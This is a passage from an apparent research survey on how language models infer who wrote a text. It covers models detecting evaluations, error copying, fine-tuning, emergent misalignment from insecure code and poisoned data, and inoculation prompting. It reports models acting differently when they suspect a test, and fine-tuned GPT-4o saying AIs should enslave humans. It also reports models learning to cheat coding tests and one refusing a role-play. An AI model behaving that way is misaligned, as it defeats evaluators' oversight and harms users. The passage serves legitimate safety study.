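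The model could read a definition's source from the tag, but it had to use other documents to infer how reliable that source was, which is how *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result. When the model later answered questions about an alias, however, a probe could not identify which tag had introduced it. The tag seems to have affected how strongly the model learned the definition, without leaving a record of the source that the model could use.

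A related experiment from the same year gave clearer results. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots from two invented news outlets that contradicted each other. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions with no source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then checked whose version the model repeated for the remaining 20:

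| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model repeated TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Here too, the text stated the source but hid its reliability. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, came closer to hiding the source itself. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 fictitious people, giving each person two conflicting sets of facts in different styles. The model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version 63.9% of the time. It also favored newspaper style over social media style (60.7%) and correct spelling over misspellings (59.5%), but had no preference between newspaper and scientific report styles.

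The texts had no labels identifying their type, so the model may have inferred the kind of source and drawn on what it had learned about such sources in pretraining. The model may also learn a fact more easily from a plain sentence than from one that opens with "Once upon a time". A general judgment about reliability would not explain why the preference for newspapers over novels was much stronger for birth dates (80.1%) than for employers (55.0%).

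The same study tested volume numbers, which work something like dates. Every text cited the same invented publication, but one set of facts came from volumes numbered below 1,000 and the other from later volumes. The model came to prefer the volumes whose claims agreed with more of the other texts. It was therefore sensitive to a stated date, but it had to infer only which period to trust. A test of date inference would remove all explicit dates from a news story and check whether the other details changed the model's prediction of, say, the tallest building.

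Chat models also respond to sources named in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models rank sources in a consistent order of credibility when facts conflict, although repeating a claim can reverse their choice. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that sources labeled as unreliable still influence models' summaries. Neither result requires a model to infer where a text came from.

### Telling a test from real use

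Developers care whether models infer a text's purpose because a model that recognizes a safety test might behave better during the test than afterwards. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts of models at work came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. Each score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

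*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The researchers didn't tell the models where the transcripts came from, so the models did infer something hidden. But the researchers asked them directly, and a model might never make this inference without being asked.

The models may also have relied on surface cues. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, so simply labeling every chat a test would score 0.60. All the models that judged transcripts of real use also rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and the identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in their ratings. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with another model did not remove this effect.

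The wording of the question could change the model's answer. GPT-5.4 usually identified transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as tests when asked about their origin, but almost never when asked about the motivation behind them. Both answers are defensible, since someone can build a test out of a real task. "Purpose" may be too vague a name for what the model infers.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about tests of their models, also measure whether models suspect, without being asked, that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), reports that in about 29% of test transcripts the model considered that it might be in a test but did not say so. The rate would have to be lower in real use to show that the model can distinguish real use from tests. Anthropic's later card for Claude Sonnet 5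 reports that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", with only modest effects on behavior so far.

In a steering experiment on Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed directions in the model's activations linked to awareness of tests and monitoring. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. The purpose a model infers for a text may therefore affect some of its behavior, although the suppressed directions might also encode general caution.

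These results all come from post-trained models, which have learned about tests from their training as assistants as well as from human text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also examined the base versions of two Olmo models. They used 16 pairs of prompts that stated the context outright, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to find a direction in each model's activations. They used this direction to separate real users' messages from benchmark questions without such labels. At the best layer, it scored above 0.7 in all six post-trained models. It also separated the two kinds of prompt in the base models, though less well.

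This suggests that a model represents inferred and stated purposes in partly the same way. As with probes for author traits, though, topic and wording could explain the result. The benchmark questions came from a dataset about honesty, while the real messages came from ordinary chats. The researchers also compared their direction with random ones, but not with a classifier that sees only the text.

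## Whether models copy the errors and skill level of the text they continue

A programmer who has made three careless mistakes in a file will probably make more. A language model that infers an author's competence should predict this, so a flawed prompt should lower the quality of what the model writes next, even when the model could do better.

Suppose that experts write half the files on a code-sharing site and get 10% of their functions wrong, while beginners write the other half and get 50% wrong. An author mixture then gives the first function in a file a 30% chance of containing a bug. After three correct functions, the chance of a bug in the next one falls to 16%, and after three buggy ones it rises to nearly 50%. Even a predictor that could write perfect code would give the same probabilities, because they describe the author's skill.

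### Buggy examples in a prompt

Researchers at OpenAI reported an early test of this prediction in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Their model, Codex, was a version of GPT fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. They wrote solutions to 30 programming problems, each with a subtle bug such as an off-by-one count. Then they gave Codex 158 problems to solve, each preceded by three other problems with either correct or buggy solutions.

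Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. With no examples, it still did worse than it could, which also fits the author mixture. Adding a comment that instructed the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. This isn't surprising on the author view, because a comment in a buggy file is weak evidence that a better programmer has taken over.

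*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code even after buggy examples, although the gap between their performance after good and buggy examples widened. The wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are better at inferring an author's competence. If buggy examples made every model lose a quarter of its correct solutions, a model that solved 8% of the problems after good examples would lose 2 percentage points, and one that solved 40% would lose 10.

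More recent models also do worse after mistakes, though the tests differ. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem and a wrong answer to it, either from the user or from the model's own earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% in math and 40% in coding. The coding test used only problems that the model had already failed once, so the model probably had little confidence in its own solutions. The models could also do badly just by repeating the wrong answer, unlike Codex, whose buggy examples solved different problems.

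### Completing code that already contains a bug

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the bug in the program that the model had to finish. In one dataset, they reversed a single operator in the opening lines, for instance by changing a plus to a minus. In the other, they used the first halves of real programs that had failed a coding contest's tests. They measured how often the finished program passed its tests:

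| Model and type of bug | Correct opening | Buggy opening | Opening removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B, reversed operator | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| InCoder-6B, reversed operator | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| CodeGen-2B, real bug | 37.8% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| InCoder-6B, real bug | 32.3% | 1.8% | 6.4% |

Performance was worse with a buggy opening than with no opening. These drops are far larger than an inference about the author's competence would explain, since in the earlier example one buggy function raises the chance of a bug in the next only from 30% to 43%.

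The task explains much of the difference. A human programmer would correct the minus sign, but the models could not change the opening, so their code could pass only if it worked around the bug. When Dinh and colleagues inspected failures by CodeGen-2B, the model had kept to its usual completion in about 90% of cases, as if the bug were not there. A model that had inferred a poor programmer would have changed its predictions, so CodeGen seems to have continued like a competent programmer who hadn't noticed a slip.

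Later models also struggled with such code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that GPT-4 completed 12% of bug-prone code correctly, compared with 30% of ordinary code. Across the study's seven models, 44% of the bugs the models made were identical to ones programmers had once made in the same code. Memorization may explain these better than inference, since the models could have seen the old versions in training. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested four recent models on adapting existing code to a new setting. The models often missed bugs caused by the change of setting and reproduced them in their own code. Neither result shows that a bug makes a model write worse code elsewhere in the program.

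### Popular falsehoods

Lin and colleagues found in *TruthfulQA* that the largest models were generally the least truthful, so this problem, like the Codex gap, got worse with size. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. On trivia questions with the same form but no popular misconception behind them, larger models did better, as they usually do.

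Part of this trend comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions and scored the answers. Small models often gave answers that were true but useless, like the one about the mirror. The researchers also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which made that model look worse. But larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between ready-made answers, and in model families that the researchers hadn't used to select questions.

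However, a model can repeat a common myth without copying the competence of its prompt. It could learn that "seven years of bad luck" often follows a broken mirror without inferring anything about authors. The default prompt contained correct answers to trivia questions, so a model that inferred a reliable author should have avoided the myths. The drop in truthfulness after a conspiracy theorist's answers, described earlier, is better evidence that models adjust to the speaker.

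Newer models do better on the benchmark. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model gave true and informative answers to 61% of the questions. GPT-3 with its helpful prompt scored 21%, and a person with internet access scored 87%. But rewording the automatic judge's instructions moved scores by seven points on identical answers. The questions have also been public since 2021, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that they have leaked into training data. A high score today may therefore reflect post-training or memorization of the benchmark, and is weak evidence of what a base model infers.

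### Raising a chess network's skill from the inside

Unlike these experiments, Karvonen's work changed a model's estimate of the author's competence directly. He used the chess networks whose activations predicted the players' ratings. He averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill" direction. He then added this direction to the network's activations or subtracted it from them while the network played 5,000 games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300.

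In some games, the board started from a position reached by 20 random moves. No skilled player would have made those moves, so a network that infers skill should expect weak play to follow. A draw counts as half a win in these results:

| Network and starting position | No steering | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
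| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the skill direction increased the larger network's win rate by a factor of 2.6 in games that started from random positions. The network must already have been able to play those moves, since Karvonen gave it no further training. The gain was much smaller in games that started from the standard position. Karvonen suggests that the players in the training data were already better than the network on average, so predicting stronger play couldn't help it much.

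This is the clearest evidence that an inferred level of skill can limit a model's performance. Subtracting the direction could have worsened play simply by damaging the model, although at least 98% of the moves remained legal. Damage is a less plausible explanation for better play. Karvonen's rating probe also classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

But steering reversed only about half of the drop that the random moves had caused. The network may also have played badly because the positions were unfamiliar, or the skill direction may have been too crude to restore all of its ability. The network was also trained only on chess, so the result doesn't show that a language model treats a buggy program the same way.

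### Playing a child or a student

A user can also ask a model to act less competent than it is. Milička and colleagues (2024) had language models simulate children, and concluded that the models can downplay their cognitive abilities to suit the character. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) objects that this wording suggests a capable speaker is holding back. It proposes saying that models can simulate entities with different abilities, which is closer to janus's distinction between a simulator and its simulacra.

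Educators want simulated students for training teachers and testing tutoring software, where realistic mistakes matter more than correct answers. A simulated student who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 should make the same mistake when adding other fractions, but might still multiply fractions correctly. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers specify a simulated student's knowledge and misconceptions. The student's errors should follow from that description, without expert shortcuts or random noise.

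Capable models often fail when asked to play a learner, a difficulty that the same paper calls the "competence paradox". *StudentSim* (2026) describes a study that found systematic differences between simulated and real students in how many problems they solved and what kinds of mistakes they made. It also reports that in work by Martynova and colleagues (2025), teachers found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one reply to the next. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines "competence leakage", in which a simulated student's answers reveal knowledge the student shouldn't have.

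More detailed instructions can help. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of GPT-4's bugs with those of real students. Without guidance, GPT-4 did not produce a plausible mix of errors. It did better when the researchers described the common errors and how often students make them. But those instructions gave GPT-4 much of the information about students that a model able to infer authors should already have.

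These failures are only weak evidence against the author view. The web contains many polished explanations of fractions and few scans of a nine-year-old's homework, so a model may have learned little about the mistakes real children make. A prompt that describes a struggling pupil also sounds like it was written by an adult, perhaps a teacher or a novelist. Invented pupils in teaching manuals are often attentive and articulate, so a model that correctly inferred such an author would write an unrealistic child.

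Most of these studies also used chat models, which are trained to be correct and helpful. *StudentSim* mentions this training as one reason the models override a description of limited ability. The training can also prevent role-play. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model that sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against demeaning stereotypes. A fairer test would give a base model the first half of a real pupil's unpublished worksheet and compare its predictions with the second half.

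### How a model can outplay everyone it imitates

A model that copies the skill of its authors might still do better than the best author in its training data. One reason is Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler reason, which requires no ability that the people who wrote the training data lack.

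Suppose several chess players face the same position, with seven reasonable moves. Each player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. A model trained on their games learns these probabilities. If it samples a move from them, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but if it always takes the most likely move, it plays the best move every time.

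Most language model software has a setting between these extremes, called the temperature, τ. It changes the probability of each option *y* to

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) ÷ Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favor the likelier options:

| Temperature | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
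| 0.25 | 98% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% |

This would work even with only one player, because each player's most frequent choice is already the best move. Having many players matters when they are good at different things. Suppose instead that each of the ten players knows the best move in a different tenth of all positions and picks at random among seven moves in the rest. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other nine spread their choices evenly. The best move therefore gets 23% of the choices and each of the other moves gets 13%. The most likely move is always the best one, although each player finds it only 23% of the time overall.

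Zhang and colleagues also prove that lowering the temperature is necessary in their setting. If *k* players are equally likely to have made the move in any position, sampling from the model gives an average score of

score of the model = (score of player 1 + … + score of player k) ÷ k

An average can't exceed the highest score, so a model that samples from a mix of authors at a temperature of 1 can't outscore the best of them if they all write about the same subjects. But a model that sampled medical answers from doctors and legal answers from lawyers could do better than either group on a mixed exam, even at that temperature. It would have to infer from each question which kind of author usually answers it.

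To test their theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on chess games from Lichess, excluding games by players rated above a set limit. The transformers trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-limit transformer's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players often play sensibly and then make a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

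#### When everyone makes the same mistake

Picking the most likely option fails when the most common choice is wrong. Suppose that in some chess position, each player falls into a trap by capturing a pawn 50% of the time, plays the best move 40% of the time and plays another move the remaining 10%. A model that samples from these probabilities plays the best move 40% of the time, but a model that picks the most likely move always captures the pawn.

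The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because these players' choices were less varied, and they found that the average variety of moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like a better player who makes random mistakes, whereas a player rated 1500 may not understand what a player rated 2000 does. Averaging can remove random mistakes but can't supply the missing understanding. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

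The same reasoning helps to explain the results of *TruthfulQA*. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely next token, and they used questions on which many people share a false belief. Lowering the temperature would not stop a model from stating a myth that most of the relevant texts repeat.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of random errors "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can surpass its sources, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They trained models on data generated by simulated experts with different knowledge, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped the models outperform those experts.

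A model can exceed the skill of the authors it imitates. When it predicts weak players' moves, sampling at a temperature close to zero removes occasional blunders but not the mistakes it predicts weak players will typically make. If the model had inferred a stronger player, its most likely move might have been different.

### Three explanations for copied errors

Apart from inference about competence, there are two other reasons why mistakes in a prompt might lead to more mistakes. A model might repeat patterns it has just seen, whoever wrote them. Or the prompt might be so unusual that the model can't process it properly. The explanations predict different results in some cases:

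| Test | Repetition | Confusion | Inferred competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problem with no earlier answer to copy | Little effect | Worse | Worse |
| Correct but very unusual examples | Copies their form | Worse | Little effect |
| Mistakes clearly made by someone else | Copies them | Worse if they are unusual | Little effect |
| Kind of new mistakes | Similar to the old ones | Many kinds | Typical of such an author |

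There is good evidence that models repeat errors in the text they continue. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models examples with correct or incorrect answers and decoded predictions from the intermediate layers. The two kinds of examples had similar effects in early layers, but after a certain layer, accuracy fell steadily when the examples were incorrect. They traced part of this drop to attention heads (components that carry information from one token position to another) that copied the false answers from earlier examples. Disabling these heads made the drop smaller. The results also show that a model can be closer to the right answer partway through its computation than at the end.

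Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that models copy more than the final answer of a failed attempt. One of their tests used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After reading a failed attempt, models produced solutions that were closer to it in structure than the ones they produced without it. This happened even when the prompt said the attempt was wrong and warned against copying it. Estimating the author's competence would not by itself explain why a model keeps the structure of an attempt labeled wrong.

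Nam and colleagues found that a correct example can also narrow a model's answers. Models shown one valid solution to a coding problem tended to reuse its approach even though others would have worked. The example contained no mistake, so an inference that its author was incompetent can't explain this.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that repetition explains less convincingly. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then checked whether the model did the next addition correctly. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters made almost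 no mistakes after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

Copying an earlier total would rarely look like a plausible answer, because the next total is usually a different number. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models drift towards "a personality that makes errors", which is close to the view that they infer an author. But the model learns from the history that the replies don't always follow from the numbers, and it could learn this about a faulty calculator without representing a person. The format may also confuse the model, since few real documents contain a hundred sums with errors inserted at random.

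The OpenAI researchers thought confusion was unlikely to be a large factor in their Codex results, because they had chosen kinds of bugs that are common on GitHub. But the positions in Karvonen's experiment were unusual, so confusion may account for some of the drop that steering didn't reverse.

On this evidence, repetition explains many of the failures in which a model sees a wrong answer to the same problem. Inference about the writer's competence is more plausible for Codex, where the buggy code was written for other problems, and for chess, where changing the model's estimate of skill improved play. But the Codex test measured only whether programs passed, so it doesn't show whether the new bugs resembled the old ones.

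A simple experiment could distinguish between the explanations in a base model. Researchers would mix functions from two invented programmers, one careful and one careless, in a single file, with a comment naming each function's author. The model would then complete a new function under each name. Repetition and confusion should affect both completions about equally, because the preceding code is the same. If the model infers competence, it should write better code under the careful programmer's name. The careless programmer's mistakes would have to vary from function to function, so that the model couldn't just associate a name with one bug.

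### What post-training changes

A base model usually has reason to treat a whole program as one person's work. A chat model reads turns by at least two speakers, and it has learned a lot in training about how one of them, the Assistant, behaves. A bug in the user's code should therefore lower its estimate of the user's skill, not the Assistant's. Mistakes in the Assistant's own earlier turns, however, are evidence about the speaker whose words the model has to predict. Nam and colleagues found that performance fell further, by more than 14%, as the number of repeated mistakes in a conversation rose from one to five.

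Training a model to reason before it answers can make it less sensitive to such mistakes. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were just as accurate at Sinha and colleagues' task when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the model's tendency to produce the most likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers when working out the new one.

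Reasoning does not always help this much. Cheng and colleagues gave reasoning models one failed solution to a competition math problem and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. These are averages over four competitions, using only fairly hard problems:

| Model | Problem alone | With one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
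| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The two proprietary models lost less than 3 points, while the smallest model in the table lost two thirds of its correct answers. Failing to notice the error can't fully explain these losses, because GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than on the problem alone even when it correctly judged that the solution was wrong. The Nemotron models, which also reason before answering, recovered most or all of their accuracy in such cases.

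Developers can also train against the problem. Nam and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the conversations used for reinforcement learning and rewarded models for correct final answers. The resulting models did 43% to 60% better after mistakes than models trained the same way without the added mistakes. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models to start over after judging an earlier attempt wrong. This also helped, but it did not fully restore the accuracy the models had without the wrong attempt.

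## Fine-tuning as evidence about who is speaking

Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so its effects carry over to every later conversation, whereas a mistake in a prompt affects only the conversation that contains it. If a network learns from a training example what kind of speaker the Assistant is, a few thousand examples on one subject could change how the Assistant behaves on every other subject.

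### From a reply to a character

Marks and colleagues base a general account of chat models, the persona selection model, on this idea. While learning to predict text, a network learns to write as many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

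Suppose developers want a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential. They could train it to reply either that it doesn't know what the instructions are or that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie. The persona selection model predicts that training the chatbot to give the first reply would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

The account also makes sense of some odd results. Models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Bird names carry no information about the number of states, but someone who uses the old names probably lived in the nineteenth century. A training set can also describe a character without showing any of its replies. Researchers fine-tuned a model on paraphrases of a sentence which said that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds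 in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

### The stronger claim that fine-tuning is conditioning

A stronger view treats fine-tuning as nothing more than Bayesian updating, with each training example serving as evidence about who is writing. The fine-tuned network would then still be a pure text predictor, but it would predict from an updated distribution over what the Assistant is like.

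Marks and colleagues call this "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. In one experiment, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its next task. Heads means a dice problem, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. When the text stopped just before the user reported the result, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, it favored whichever result led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The missing word is the user's, so if fine-tuning had changed only how the model represents the Assistant, the model would still predict a fair coin.

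Fine-tuning may also add abilities that a model could not gain by choosing among existing personas. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small models seem to have acquired new skills after being fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles.

Much of the original predictor survives post-training, however. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as a line in a programmer's notebook file and completed the file. The persona selection model is therefore only the claim that the Assistant's character explains much of what a chat model does, and that training examples change this character roughly as evidence would.

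### Insecure code and the wish to enslave humanity

The best-known evidence comes from an accidental discovery. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with simple Python tasks, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it.

The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. In some answers it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues had selected these questions, and on a wider set the rate was about 6%. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

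A model fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the study, co-author Evans adds that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. It therefore behaved differently from a jailbroken model, which had learned to accept such requests.

The most informative control kept the insecure replies but changed the requests. Users now asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. The model trained on this data practiced writing the same flaws but gave almost no misaligned answers. If the code itself had caused the misalignment, the two models should have behaved alike. The new requests changed what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

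Emergent misalignment also occurs in base models, where it depends heavily on the speaker's label. Betley and colleagues compared a format in which a "User" talks to an "Assistant" with one in which "User_1" talks to "User_2":

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers as "Assistant" | Misaligned answers as "User_2" |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 58.2% | 5.6% |
| Secure code | 2.6% | 1.6% |

These base models had no trained-in Assistant for fine-tuning to corrupt, so the effect does not require post-training. The difference between the columns fits the persona selection model, which predicts that the code changes how the network represents the Assistant more than how it represents people in general. The rates are not comparable with GPT-4o's 20%, because base models have to be asked questions in a format resembling the training data. Evans explains that they otherwise reply with code, and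 that this format makes every fine-tuned model more misaligned.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about other subjects caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, as we might expect if obvious mistakes could be taken as jokes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the original result in GPT-4o, where deception increased the most (by 23 percentage points), but cites a study that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. A general account of how networks learn about speakers would have to explain such exceptions.

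### Working out the update

We can use Bayes' rule to see why a security flaw might be such strong evidence about its writer. Suppose every programmer is either careful, careless or malicious. Before training, the network gives a 90% probability that the Assistant is careful, 8% that it is careless and 2% that it is malicious. A careful programmer puts a flaw into a simple task 1% of the time, a careless one 30% and a malicious one 90%.

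The calculation works as in the health forum example. After one flawed reply, the products are 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 for careful, 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.024 for careless and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for malicious, which add up to 0.051. A second flawed reply repeats the step:

| Kind of programmer | Before training | After one flaw | After two flaws | After one requested flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 18% | Under 1% | 90% |
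| Careless | 8% | 47% | 31% | 8% |
| Malicious | 2% | 35% | 69% | 2% |

Carelessness best explains a single flaw in the code, but after a second flaw, malice becomes the more likely explanation. A malicious programmer would probably also give harmful advice and say hostile things about people, so the network's predictions change even on subjects absent from the training data.

In the last column, the user has asked for the flaw, so say 90% of careful and careless programmers and 95% of malicious ones would write one. Because these rates are so close, the reply barely changes the probability of each kind of programmer. This matches the teaching control.

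#### How much depends on the assumptions

These numbers are invented, and critics of the persona selection model have objected that other reasonable numbers would predict the opposite result. Plenty of well-meaning programmers write insecure code out of ignorance. If careless programmers also produced these flaws 90% of the time, they would stay four times as likely as malicious ones however many flawed replies the network saw, and the probability of malice would never rise above 20%. The critics argue that if fine-tuning on insecure code had produced a merely sloppy Assistant, people would have called that a success for the persona selection model as well.

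Defenders reply that the flaws in this dataset don't look like ordinary sloppiness. By one estimate, about a sixth of the replies insert an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. Defenders add that they need to explain only why malicious answers became more common, not why they became the norm. This is a fair answer for this dataset, but it relies on a judgment about what the flaws suggest. A stricter test would first measure how likely different kinds of programmers are to write such replies, then use those likelihoods to predict the results of fine-tuning. One way to estimate them is to measure the probability a base model assigns to each flawed reply after descriptions of different programmers.

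#### Why the malice spreads beyond code

An Assistant that is malicious only when it writes code would be enough to explain the training data. Evans suggests that the malice becomes general because nothing in the data is evidence against it. In Bayesian terms, "always malicious" and "malicious only in Python" predict the flawed replies equally well, so training doesn't change their relative probability. "Always malicious" was already more probable, because few people in ordinary text are malicious only in Python.

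This explanation predicts that adding harmless conversations to the training data should favor the narrower hypothesis. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions. When they told it to write its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

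Another of their datasets contained harmless recipes and fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but gave one 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts.

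#### Where the arithmetic fails

The worked example explains the direction of the change better than its size, because its update is much too fast if taken literally. In the example, the probability of malice exceeds 99.9% after ten flawed replies, but GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 and still answered most questions normally. The Decoder reports that a set of 500 different examples caused little misalignment. Part of the difference may be that malicious people don't show their malice in every sentence. Training also takes many small steps, and each step may not change the probabilities by as much as Bayes' rule would. Evans describes a gradual process in which insecure code and misaligned answers become more common together.

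### Asking for the bad behavior during training

The teaching control suggests a way to prevent unwanted generalization. If a training set contains bad behavior that developers can't remove, they can add an instruction that asks for that behavior, then remove the instruction after training. With the instruction present, the behavior is evidence of obedience rather than of bad character in the Assistant. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting and not bullying. Two teams introduced this technique, called inoculation prompting, at about the same time.

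In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions the same way. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals.

They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. It greatly reduced misaligned answers on all three. The wording had to describe the problem. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similar one that did not mention the errors failed.

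One of the three datasets contained only harmless answers expressing unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still picks up ill intent from these answers. The persona selection model can accommodate this result, since someone who gives such answers may be trying to annoy people, but the result would have been hard to predict.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four other kinds of flawed training data. In one case, they trained a base version of Qwen 2 on solutions to programming problems. Every solution was a cheat that returned the expected answer to the one test shown. With ordinary training prompts, the model learned to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on the given test, it cheated less and solved more problems properly. With two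 of the four instructions they tried, it solved more than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one about avoiding another programming language, did much worse.

#### Why it works

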